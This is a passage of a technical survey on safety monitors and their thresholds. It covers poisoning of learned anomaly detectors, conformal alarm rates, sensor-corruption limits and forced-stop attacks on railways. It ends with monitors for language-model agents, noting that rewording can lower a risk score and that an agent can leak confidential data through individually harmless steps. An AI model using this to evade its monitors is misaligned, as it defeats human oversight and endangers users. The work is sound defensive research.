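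Ten months later, Kravchik and colleagues reported much greater success with seven simulated attacks, all on water-level sensors. When the detector looked at only two time steps, interpolation hid all seven attacks, using between 1 and 11 poisoned samples. When it looked at 30, interpolation still hid six, but needed between 5 and 39 samples. The exception slowly lowered a reported water level to make a tank overflow, and was one of three attacks tested at a stricter threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.2. At 0.1, interpolation hid this attack only from the detector that looked at two time steps, whereas at 0.2, one or two samples were enough for every number of time steps tested.

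The size of the attacks probably explains part of the difference. Many attacks in the first study pushed a reading far beyond anything in the training data, in one case to 1.8 times the normal maximum. The second study created its attacks by altering normal data, and none changed a reading by more than the width of its normal range. In earlier tests on artificial signals, both studies found that attacks within the normal range were easier to hide. Together, the studies suggest that poisoning can hide moderate attacks but is less effective at hiding extreme ones. Moderate attacks can still cause harm, since a false but normal water-level reading can make a tank overflow.

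Kravchik and colleagues also tested some defences. Lowering the threshold made poisoning slower or impossible, and on this dataset they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Using longer sequences also helped, with little loss of accuracy. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side helped more, at least on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, the attacker needed 8 samples against the short detector alone, 5 against the long one and 62 against both. Those 62 samples are about six times as much data as the original training set. Genuine changes in a real plant might undo such a long attack before it finished. Neither study ran an attack on a working plant, and both methods computed false readings too slowly for real-time use.

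Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 detectors on data from the same plant after adding attack samples labelled as normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand this contamination. Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours were affected most, because a few attack samples in the training data give later attacks close neighbours. Four others stayed fairly stable, including one based on principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns in the data as a whole. Neural networks were in between.

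That ranking may not hold against a deliberate attacker. Ozbek and colleagues did not design their samples to exploit each detector, and they note that Rubinstein and colleagues had already distorted detectors based on principal component analysis with poisoned data designed for that purpose. Ozbek and colleagues also set every threshold on clean data, which a monitor that relearns in the field may not have.

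### Adaptive conformal inference

Some learned thresholds come with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an attacker. The best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). It puts a range around each prediction and adjusts the width so that, in the long run, a chosen share α of the true values falls outside. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a reading is outside the range.

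The method keeps a working value α(t), which starts at α. It sets the width so that a share α(t) of past prediction errors would have been outside. After each reading, it updates the working value:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the reading was outside the range and 0 if it was inside. A reading outside lowers the working value, which widens the next range. A reading inside raises it slightly, which narrows the range. The step size γ sets the speed: a large step adapts quickly but makes the range fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

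They tested the method on stock prices, aiming for 10% of values to fall outside the range. The proportion inside stayed close to 90% over two-year periods. With a fixed setting, it sometimes fell far below that, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

After *T* readings, the guarantee is

|share outside − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ × *T*).

If the working value falls below zero, the range becomes unlimited, so no reading can be outside it and the value must rise. If the value goes above one, the range is empty, so every reading is outside it and the value must fall. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if the share of readings outside the range approaches the target rate in the long run.

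The share of readings that fall outside can take a long time to approach its target. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, it could still be 18 percentage points off after 1,000 readings and 1.8 points off after 10,000.

The more serious problem for a safety trigger is that the guarantee covers only how often alarms occur and doesn't ensure that they occur when there is danger. Suppose an attack puts every reading far outside the range. Each alarm lowers the working value by 0.0045, so after 23 alarms in a row it is below zero and the range is unlimited. From then on, the monitor raises an alarm about once in ten checks, as guaranteed, however extreme the readings become. A trigger with a required duration of two or more checks can then no longer fire during the attack.

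A trigger that stops a machine also needs a much lower alarm rate than 10%. With a target of one false alarm in 10,000 checks and the same step size, a single alarm pushes the working value so far below zero that no other alarm can occur for about 9,800 checks, or 2.7 hours at one check a second. An attacker could provoke one false alarm, wait for the operator to restart the system, and then attack freely. A step size of 0.0001 would avoid this, but it could then take 100 million checks, or more than three years, before the guarantee ensures an alarm rate within one in 10,000 of the target.

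The guarantee also depends on correct feedback about which predictions were right. In many uses this feedback comes from a person, another program or a message over a network. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies how a closely related method behaves when some of these reports are false. Suppose the target is 10% and a random 5% of reports are wrong. The method adjusts the limit until 10% of outcomes are reported as outside the range, but only 5.6% actually are, so the limit is too loose. If more than 10% of reports are wrong, even an unlimited range produces too many reported misses, and the limit keeps rising. In the paper's image-classification experiments, the ranges also grew as false reports became more frequent.

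An attacker can do more damage than random noise by falsifying reports in only one direction, because the errors never cancel out. Wang and colleagues propose ignoring reports that cannot be true, such as a reported miss when the range includes every possible value. This stops the limit from drifting without bound, but the method still accepts false reports while the limit is at normal values.

### Threats that the data do not contain

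Even data that attackers haven't tampered with may be a poor guide to the right threshold, because they rarely include the next attack. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters for monitors that reject unreliable predictions from image classifiers. They combined three image datasets, two neural networks and four monitoring methods into 24 monitors, and exposed each to nine threats: three kinds of unfamiliar image, three kinds of distortion (changed brightness, pixelation and blur) and three attacks that alter an image to fool the network.

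For each threat, the threshold was chosen using one of four sets of data: normal images alone, normal images with that threat, normal images with the eight other threats, or normal images with all nine threats. The thresholds worked best when the data included that threat and no others. With all nine threats in the data, the thresholds did no better than when that threat was missing, because the other eight outweighed it. When the coming threat was unknown, using normal images alone worked best.

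That result depended on how the researchers scored a threshold. They did best with the square root of

(share of wrong predictions rejected) × (share of correct predictions accepted),

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. The more common F1 score chose a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, until the researchers balanced the data.

The study ranks the methods but does not show how much safety each one adds, and its thresholds stayed fixed after tuning. Dang and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations may be too optimistic, because many assumed that the designers already knew the threat. This still raises a doubt about monitors that relearn, since tuning on last month's data can adapt a monitor to recent conditions but gives it no particular advantage against a new attack.

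### Defences inside the learning process

The time needed for poisoning grows in proportion to the length of the window. Kravchik and Shabtai similarly found that the amount of poison needed against autoencoders grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. Whether a longer window is worthwhile depends on how fast the system itself changes. With a window of 100,000 readings, the pump's learned average lags behind its wear by only about 0.2 amps, while the 3-radius attack takes seven months. If operators moved the pump to a new task every few weeks, the average learned over that window would never catch up.

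Limiting each source's share of the data gives stronger protection because it caps the total shift in the threshold instead of delaying it. But the monitor must be able to distinguish the sources, and an attacker who can pose as many users or has compromised most of the sensors can evade the limit.

**Checks on held-out data.** Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and testing its effect on false alarms before the detector learns from it. This works well for their detector because its accepted region has a fixed size, so moving it towards an attack also moves it away from normal data. A neural network, however, can learn to accept the attack while still accepting everything normal. Both water-plant studies required attacks to pass a test on clean data, and in the second study most of them passed. Defenders could also test each update on recorded attacks,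 but this covers only attacks they have thought of.

Another check compares the system's recent performance with a reference that new data cannot move. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's average error since deployment, using a few correct answers and many computer-generated ones. They use the correct answers to remove the bias in the generated ones. Their monitor raises an alarm when

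lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance.

Designers can choose the maximum probability that this check ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. An attacker cannot gradually shift the reference, but one who controls the source of the correct answers could falsify them.

The check also gets slower over time because it averages the error over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the original error is 5%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the error suddenly rises to 30%. Even without the statistical margins, the average takes 250 steps to cross the 10% limit if the rise comes after 1,000 normal steps, and 2,500 steps if it comes after 10,000.

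**Freezing updates.** Kloft and Laskov also propose that the detector stop learning and return to an earlier, safe state when false alarms exceed a set rate. This closes a gap in the formula for a limited share, which assumes that the detector keeps learning from every honest point. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. If updates stop when the false-alarm rate reaches *q*, the expected shift is at most

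(*v* + *q* × (1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*) × (1 − *q*)) radii.

When the attacker's share is 5% and *q* is 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. That small increase can still matter, since the easiest web exploit in the study lay 0.058 radii outside the accepted region.

A false-alarm rate as low as 0.5% is hard to measure because it amounts to only two or three false alarms in a test set of 500 requests. If the normal rate is 0.1%, about 1.4% of such tests would still produce three or more false alarms by chance and freeze the detector unnecessarily. A larger test set would reduce these mistakes, but collecting it delays every update.

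Freezing has a more basic weakness because genuine changes also cause false alarms. When a pump starts a new task, the rule stops the monitor from learning just when learning matters most. An attacker can also provoke false alarms to keep the monitor frozen. The limit then falls further behind the real system until it causes false alarms by itself, and the attacker has forced the system to stop.

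A monitor could relearn its threshold only when a separate drift detector reports that the data have changed. But *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common drift detectors miss changes that follow certain patterns. If the monitor also keeps learning between reports, an attacker could use such a pattern to poison it without setting off the detector. Defenders who cannot rule this out can set a fixed outer limit on the learned threshold, which restricts how far poisoning can move it.

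## What happens when the monitor's measurements are corrupted

A monitor compares measurements with a threshold, so an attacker who corrupts the measurements may defeat it even if the threshold is well protected. If the attacker can make a safe and a dangerous condition produce exactly the same measurements, no fixed or dynamic threshold can tell them apart. The monitor can avoid the danger by stopping the system whenever danger is possible, but then the attacker can stop the system at will.

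### Identical readings from safe and unsafe conditions

A hypothetical vehicle has two sensors that measure the distance to an obstacle, and it should brake when the obstacle is within 3 metres. One sensor reads 2 metres and the other reads 6. The designers know that an attacker may control one of the sensors, but not which. Either the obstacle is 2 metres away and the attacker has raised one reading, or it is 6 metres away and the attacker has lowered the other. The monitor receives the same readings in both cases, so it has to respond in the same way. If it applies the brakes, the vehicle may stop unnecessarily, and if it doesn't, the vehicle may crash.

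Recomputing the threshold does not help when a safe vehicle and one in danger produce the same measurements. A formula or a learning rule gives the same limit whenever its inputs are the same, and a schedule gives the same limit at the same time of day. A randomised threshold has the same probability of triggering a stop in both cases, so if it stops the vehicle in danger 90% of the time, it stops the safe one just as often.

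If one of two sensors is corrupted, adding a third lets the monitor identify the correct reading, because the two uncorrupted sensors will agree. If the attacker may control two sensors, the monitor needs five, because four readings could split two against two. In general, tolerating *q* corrupted sensors requires 2*q* + 1 sensors that all measure the same thing.

Checking the residual doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In the water tank from earlier, an attacker who controlled only the level sensor had to keep each false residual small. An attacker who also controls the inlet valve can let in an extra centimetre of water every second and subtract the added height from the reported level. The water then rises 30 centimetres in half a minute, but the residual is the same as on a normal day, so even a threshold of zero would not reveal the attack. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability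 of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, call such attacks strictly stealthy and point out that they are impossible to detect.

### The theorem

Most systems have sensors that measure different things, but some can still check one another. For example, a series of position readings also gives the speed, which can be compared with a speed sensor's reading. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi extended the counting rule to such systems in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). They proved that a computer can reconstruct a system's full condition despite *q* corrupted sensors exactly when any two different conditions would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

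Al-Eryani, in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applied this result to the monitor that switches to a fallback. The system follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + a(k),

where *x* is its condition, *u* the controller's commands, *y* the readings and *a* the attacker's changes to them. The changes can be of any size but affect at most *q* measurement channels. The attacker also influences the untrusted controller. The safety requirement is a limit on H x, which contains only the quantities that matter for safety.

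Without noise or reaction delay, a monitor that interrupts the controller only when the trigger condition is really met can guarantee safety if and only if the readings still determine H x after the removal of any 2*q* channels. In symbols, let C′ be C without the rows for those channels. Then, for every choice of 2*q* channels,

if C′ Aᵏ z = 0 for all k, then H z = 0.

A difference *z* between two conditions that never shows up in the remaining channels must therefore be irrelevant to safety. (Al-Eryani uses "trigger set" for the conditions in which the monitor stays quiet, the opposite of its meaning earlier.)

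The number is 2*q* because the monitor isn't told which channels the attacker controls. Each possible explanation of the readings treats up to *q* channels as corrupted, so any two explanations together treat at most 2*q* as corrupted. Both must match the readings from all the remaining channels. If those readings determine H x, both explanations give the same answer about safety.

If a difference is visible on only 2*q* channels, an attacker who controls half of them can erase it there. The difference remains visible on the other half, but it looks as if an attacker who controls that half had created it. For example, two false readings out of four can create a tie.

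The attacker must also be able to move the system in the hidden direction. In a simulated six-cell network, a controller could do this with three or more actuators but not with one or two.

The restriction on when the monitor may interrupt is essential. Without it, the monitor could always keep the system safe by stopping it whenever at least one possible explanation of the readings is dangerous. This would work however many channels the attacker controls, as long as the monitor allows for that many. The condition determines whether the monitor can keep the system safe without needless stops.

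### What noise changes

Suppose the vehicle has three distance sensors, each accurate to within 10 centimetres, and the attacker controls one. A distance is plausible if it is within 10 centimetres of at least two readings. With only three readings, any two plausible distances must both be within 10 centimetres of the same reading, so they are at most 20 centimetres apart. A monitor that acts on the nearest plausible distance never brakes too late but may brake up to 20 centimetres early.

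For the general case, Al-Eryani proves that the plausible values of H x can differ by at most

2 × noise ÷ margin,

where the noise is its total size over the period the monitor looks back on. The margin measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in H x after the worst removal of 2*q* channels. To avoid needless stops, designers have to leave at least this much room between the controller's normal operating range and the trigger. In one example the room is 0.1 and the margin 0.913. A noise level of 0.03 gives a spread of 0.066, which fits, but a level of 0.1 gives 0.219, which doesn't.

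This result assumes the noise has an upper limit. Ordinary random noise occasionally takes extreme values, which may cause the monitor to wrongly rule out the true condition. The guarantee then holds only as often as the monitor avoids that mistake.

Designers can also overestimate how many corrupted channels a system can tolerate. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from a simulated network that tolerates one. The model was off by only 0.14%, but an exact mathematical test on it found a tolerance of three. The small errors made hidden differences faintly visible in the model, although real noise would have covered them. Requiring a minimum margin corrected the result to one.

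### Five monitors in a simulated radio network

In Al-Eryani's main experiment, a learned controller balances traffic in a mobile network of six cells arranged in a ring. The system's condition is each cell's load relative to its target, scaled so that 1 means overload. When one cell sheds load, its neighbours receive it. The monitor reads eight channels. Six are load estimates based on phone reports, which an attacker with devices in a cell can influence. The other two are counters inside the base stations.

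This network tolerates one corrupted channel. The simulated attacker corrupted two and used the controller to push the load in a direction that only four channels could show. Five monitors faced the same attack:

| Monitor | Switched to the fallback | Highest load deviation (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the attacker's version | Never | 52.9, over the limit from step 16 |
| Uses the least-squares estimate | Step 14 | 0.770 |
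| Stops as soon as the readings are ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Acts on every consistent condition | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| The same, but with outdated estimates | Step 18 | 18.5, over the limit from step 16 |

The first monitor finds the conditions that could explain the readings but uses only one of them, and the attacker can choose which one. When the load crossed the limit, the monitor's estimate was 65 times too low and still falling.

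The fourth monitor switches when any of the possible conditions has reached the trigger. The true condition is always among them, so corrupted measurements can't prevent the monitor from switching when the danger is real. It also let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that stopped at the first sign of ambiguity.

The least-squares monitor uses the condition that best fits all eight channels. Its estimate was too low, but the uncorrupted channels pulled it up far enough to reach the trigger, so the monitor stayed safe. However, the attack was designed to create two perfect explanations, not to distort a best fit. An attacker targeting this monitor might pull its estimate down further with larger false values, so the result is weak evidence that the method is secure.

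The last row shows the effect of a delay. The monitor needs several readings to work out the network's condition, and the result describes the condition at the start of those readings. In this unstable network, a deviation can grow by 48% per step, so the monitor has to calculate how far the load may have moved since then. Without that correction, it switched two steps after the load crossed the limit.

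These results all come from a small, noise-free linear model that the attacker knew exactly. When the attacker's model had a 1% error, traces of the attack became detectable in 92% of 400 trials, and when it had a 0.5% error, they became detectable in 76%. Moving-target defences can therefore help.

Adding software that reads the same channels does not help. Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that gave five software agents trust scores based on how well their reports agreed. When one agent's reports were wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During the attack, all five agents accurately reported the readings they received, no score fell below 0.48, and the load deviation reached 35.1.

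### Steering instead of stopping

When several conditions are possible, a system may be able to keep operating if it can find a command that is safe in all of them. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, simulated a vehicle that can move in any direction on a flat surface. Along each of two axes, two sensors measure its position and two measure its speed, making eight in total. The attacker falsified three of them, using readings from an invented journey that obeyed the laws of motion.

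The controller tried all 56 ways of picking five sensors to treat as honest and found four possible starting conditions, including the true one. It could not narrow them down further, so at each step it changed the planned command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle inside its permitted area in all four cases. Both the real path and the invented one stayed inside the area, and the commands remained close to the original plan.

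This works only if one command is safe in every possible case. If the vehicle may be at either edge of a narrow road, steering away from one edge can take it over the other.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 40 sensors, 15 of them corrupted, there would be about 40 billion. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) examines ways to find a safe command with less computation, such as using only the most recent readings.

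### Trusted measurement channels

So far the attacker could corrupt any *q* channels. Designers often know that some are out of reach: someone who controls a few phones can't rewrite a counter inside a base station. Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels the six-cell network tolerates with different numbers of these trusted counters:

| Trusted counters | Attacker can corrupt any channel | Attacker can corrupt only the six phone channels |
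|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the number of corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate rises from two to six if the attacker can't reach the counters. Load moves between neighbouring cells, so the three counters' readings over time are enough to reconstruct the load in all six cells. The monitor then doesn't need the phones' readings, so it doesn't matter how many of them are false. Two counters in the positions used for the experiment don't provide enough information, so the monitor still depends on the phones and tolerates only one corrupted channel.

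The position of the counters can matter as much as their number. Two counters in neighbouring cells tolerated two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated one. This result is specific to the ring, and intuition is a poor guide to other layouts, but designers can calculate a layout's tolerance before building it. Al-Eryani's faster method took about three minutes for a network of 500 cells.

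Designers can also narrow the safety requirement. If it covers only the total load, rather than the load in every cell, the network with two counters tolerates three corrupted channels instead of one. This helps only if an overload in a single cell is acceptable.

A sensor connected directly to the monitor can still give false readings. Tan and colleagues describe earlier research in which attackers falsified a vehicle's speed readings by physical means. The anti-lock brakes responded to the false speed, which could make the driver lose control.

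An attacker can also succeed when the monitor's trusted readings are accurate. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker whose phones generated real traffic in one cell. The fallback kept the network within its limits with up to 2 extra sessions per period, but failed at 5. The monitor detected the overload and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough.

### Forced stops

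Acting on every possible condition prevents the attacker from hiding a danger, but makes false alarms easier to cause. An attacker who can make a dangerous condition look possible can force the fallback at any time. Al-Eryani concludes that no monitor limited to the corrupted channels can prevent this without risking safety.

A simple voting rule shows the trade-off. If a vehicle has *n* sensors and stops when *k* of them report danger, an attacker needs

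- *k* sensors to force a stop, and
- *n* − *k* + 1 sensors to prevent one.

The number of sensors an attacker must corrupt to blind a vehicle and the number needed to halt it always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of sensors. If a vehicle with three sensors stops on any single warning, the attacker must corrupt all three to blind it but only one to halt it. If it requires two warnings, the attacker needs two sensors for either purpose. Changing *k*, the number of warnings required, only shifts protection from one attack to the other, so designers have to add sensors to improve both.

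Railways provide the clearest real cases, and the attackers there did not need to falsify a sensor. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting a radio signal that orders an emergency stop. According to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023), the system had no encryption or authentication, and by design it let any train or trackside post stop all trains nearby. This is equivalent to setting *k* = 1 in the voting rule and counting anyone who owns a suitable radio as a sensor. Police arrested two men, but according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023), the same signal stopped another 25 trains in four regions two days later.

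Authentication makes such an attack harder but does not rule it out. On 5 April 2026, a university student in Taiwan sent a false alarm over the high-speed railway's radio network. He had analysed the network's signals and copied the codes into his own radios, and one legislator said he had got past seven layers of verification. The control centre followed its procedure and ordered four trains to stop, delaying them for 48 minutes, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

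If a system stops whenever it loses an input, an attacker may not need to forge anything to stop it. In June 2026, a fault in the railway radio network halted trains all over Germany. SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) says that engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes and that there was no evidence of a cyberattack. An attacker who caused the same failure would also have halted the trains.

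### When stopping is dangerous

A railway is one of the better places for a forced stop, because signals can keep other trains away, but the way a train stops still matters. A Ukrainian news site reported, in *У Польщі намагалися пустити під укіс потяг із пальним для України*, that a man riding in the cab of a locomotive in Poland suddenly applied the emergency brakes in three wagons, and that police suspected sabotage. The train was carrying 37 tanks of fuel and could have derailed, according to the report, which gives few details.

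On a motorway, a car that brakes hard because of a false reading can be hit from behind. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind is following at the same speed, 30 metres back, and takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking just as hard. The second car still hits the first, at a relative speed of 12 metres per second. If the first car braked at 2 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind could easily stop in time. But the first car would then need 225 metres to stop instead of 56, which is far too long if there is a real obstacle ahead.

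Aircraft have a different problem, because staying in the air uses energy. The example drone from the beginning needs 42% of its charge to return from 9 kilometres away. If an attacker forces it to hover there with 60% left, after nine minutes it can no longer get home. Landing at once avoids this, but the drone may come down on water, on a road or where the attacker can take it. The fallback therefore needs its own trigger to end the hovering while the drone can still return.

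Slowing down can also be the wrong choice when vehicles have to coordinate. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, give an example in which two vehicles approach a crossing on different roads. Each can move only at a speed of 1 or 3, so neither can stop. One vehicle is at position 2 and the other is at position 4, but the attacker reports the second at 5. Ordinary disturbances could explain the difference, so no alarm sounds.

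An ordinary supervisor, the program that sets the vehicles' speeds, now allows both to go slowly. This can make a collision unavoidable from their true positions. The researchers' supervisor checks every position the vehicles could be in, rules out the slow option and sends the second vehicle ahead at full speed.

Protecting against longer attacks leaves the supervisor less able to adjust the vehicles' speeds. It can keep adjusting them if it is designed for attacks that last at most one time step, but if it allows for attacks of four steps or more, it has to choose the speeds at the start and keep to them until the vehicles have crossed. The method also assumes that each vehicle's first position report is uncorrupted, so it does not protect against an attacker who invents or hides a vehicle.

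### Delays, graded responses and restart conditions

Designers can make a forced stop less harmful by having the system wait for confirmation or respond in stages, or by changing how it restarts. The table shows the first two applied to the car on the motorway.

| Response to a warning at 30 m/s | Distance to stop if the danger is real | Speed lost if the warning ends just before one second |
|---|---|---|
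| Brake fully at once | 56 m | 8 m/s |
| Wait one second, then brake fully | 86 m | None |
| Brake gently for one second, then fully | 78 m | 2 m/s |

Braking gently during the wait recovers 8 of the 30 metres that the car would otherwise lose to the delay, and a brief false alarm still barely affects the car behind. None of these responses stops an attacker who can sustain the false reading for longer than a second. To stop that attacker, the second stage must depend on a different sensor, preferably one the attacker can't reach.

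The time available for confirmation is also limited. If the car's sensors have a range of 80 metres, full braking from 30 metres per second leaves 24 metres to spare, which the car would cover in 0.8 seconds at that speed. From 15 metres per second, it leaves 66 metres, or 4.4 seconds. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) sets a similar limit for mobile networks, requiring that the total time to decide, check and carry out a command fit within the control deadline.

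A required duration that depends on speed can therefore filter out more false alarms than a fixed one without making the car less safe. But a falsely low speed reading would make the monitor wait too long.

Restart conditions determine how much downtime each forced stop causes. If control returns as soon as the reading looks normal, the system may switch back and forth faster than it can respond. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a study of software agents that manage a mobile network, sets a minimum of 8 seconds between switches because a change takes about 7 seconds to pass through the control loop. A minimum time prevents rapid switching but doesn't keep the system available. If each stop lasts 8 seconds and an attacker can force a new one two seconds after every restart, the system runs only 20% of the time.

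Requiring a person to inspect the system before it restarts gives better protection against real dangers. In Taiwan, the false alarm, a single radio message, stopped trains for 20 minutes until staff had completed inspections, according to the operator's statement in an earlier Taipei Times report.

No restart rule should rely only on the reading that caused the stop. An attacker who controls that reading could keep the system stopped, or restart it while the danger is still there. If no independent reading is available, the system can restart at reduced speed. A vehicle then needs much less room to stop if the all-clear is false.

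## Triggers for software agents built on language models

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act, for example by running commands, sending emails or making payments. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the software carries it out. A monitor can check each call before it is carried out, then allow it, hold it or stop the agent.

The quantity compared with the threshold is usually a risk score that another model assigns to what the agent writes or proposes to do. An attacker may be able to lower this score by wording the same request differently. A false distance reading can be checked by measuring the real distance with a second sensor, but a risk score is one model's judgement of a text and has no physical quantity to check it against.

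A vehicle moving at 3 metres per second can't travel 10 metres in the next second, so designers can calculate the last moment at which braking still works. A software agent has no such physical limit and can go from reading a file to deleting a database in a single call. The monitor therefore has to check each call before the software runs it.

Harm can also build up over many harmless-looking steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaks confidential data by finding an internal file, moving it into a workspace folder and later creating a public sharing link. A monitor that scores every step separately may never fire, because each step looks routine.

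Most designs update the score at every step and keep the threshold fixed. Two designs from 2026 also adjust the threshold, but one can only make it more cautious and the other can only make it less cautious.

### One calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested one of the simplest triggers. While a language model writes, a second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

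They set the threshold using examples already labelled safe or unsafe. If a candidate threshold wrongly flags *k* of *n* safe examples, it is acceptable when

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the designer will accept. The monitor uses the highest acceptable threshold, because that one catches the most unsafe outputs. With 99 safe examples and a target of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 safe examples and no false alarms among them.

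The guarantee is that at most a share ε of safe outputs will cause an alarm, averaged over possible sets of examples. This guarantee covers a whole conversation or solution, however many times the monitor checks it. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate within ε for nearly all possible sets of examples, but it catches fewer unsafe outputs. Both versions assume that new outputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

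Schirmer and colleagues compared this single-threshold trigger with e-valuator, a method that Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. E-valuator trains a separate statistical model for each step and accumulates evidence that the output is going wrong. Both methods monitored two language models solving mathematics problems. One model got 90% right and the other 26%. E-valuator caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the single threshold, which typically raised its alarm about halfway through a solution. On the weaker model, one version of e-valuator exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate when that rate was set at 5% and at 10%.

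The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. On a dataset of harmful text, with a verifier trained for that task, the single threshold caught nearly every unsafe output. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, every method caught less than 80% of unsafe outputs with a general-purpose verifier. The language model's own confidence in its words can also serve as a score and needs no separate verifier. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, it caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the verifier.

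The stateless test did about as well as the cumulative one here, whereas in the water tank it left attackers much more room. But the people who wrote the provocative conversations were trying to fool the language model and had no monitor in mind, so they weren't trying to stay just above the threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is only as resistant to attack as its verifier. Like the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't ensure that the monitor catches attacks. They can also calibrate the threshold to limit missed detections, which e-valuator can't do. But that guarantee covers only unsafe outputs like those in the examples, so it no longer applies if an attacker searches for harmful text that the verifier rates as safe.

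### Scores that carry risk forward

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that estimates how long patients live. A conversation "survives" as long as the language model keeps giving its correct answer. Nine models answered questions and then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change their answers, for example by appealing to emotion or expert opinion.

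If S(*t*) is the estimated chance of surviving beyond turn *t*, the risk of failure within the next two turns is

1 − S(*t*+2) / S(*t*).

With S(3) = 0.8 and S(5) = 0.6, the risk after turn 3 is 25%. The monitor recalculates this risk at every turn and compares it with a threshold that stays fixed after training.

The survival model gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of 88 failing conversations, usually two turns ahead. It also gave a warning in 19% of the 52 conversations that didn't fail. A simpler monitor that only measured changes of subject gave warnings in 62% of the failing conversations and 32% of the others. The survival model caught more failures with fewer false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come merely from a more sensitive threshold.

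Li and colleagues calculated these results from recorded conversations, and the follow-up messages were scripted in advance without regard to the monitor. The failures were wrong answers in a chat, not harmful actions by an agent.

An attacker who knew the model might be able to exploit it by steering the conversation slowly, because abrupt changes between messages raise its estimate of risk, while gradual change over the whole conversation lowers it. It isn't clear that gradual change makes failure less likely. Conversations that go longer without failing have more time to accumulate change, which could produce the same pattern. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

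DreamGuard applies the idea of a running risk estimate to agents' actions. Before each tool call, it does the following:

1. It updates a compact memory of everything the agent has done so far.
2. It predicts the state that would follow if the software carried out the call.
3. It scores the chance that the call itself does harm, and separately the chance that the run is heading towards harm.
4. It combines the first score with two averages of the second. One average fades gradually and the other covers only the last few steps.
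5. It blocks the call if the first score reaches one threshold, or holds it if the combined score reaches another.

Leaving out its adjustable weights, the combined score is

1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*).

Three weak signals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 combine to give 0.66, which would exceed a threshold of 0.5 although none would alone. Lin and colleagues calibrate both thresholds on safe runs and then leave them fixed, so only the scores change during operation.

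On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and interrupted 3.7% of safe ones. On average, it intervened 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, so 3.7% is probably a single false alarm. On another benchmark, removing DreamGuard's memory raised the share of safe runs it interrupted from 10% to 74%.

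DreamGuard's thresholds transferred poorly. Lin and colleagues calibrated them on SafetyDrift and used them unchanged on three other benchmarks, where DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and interrupted 10% to 29% of safe ones. Calibration gives no guarantee for tasks unlike those in the calibration data, and agents often receive new kinds of task.

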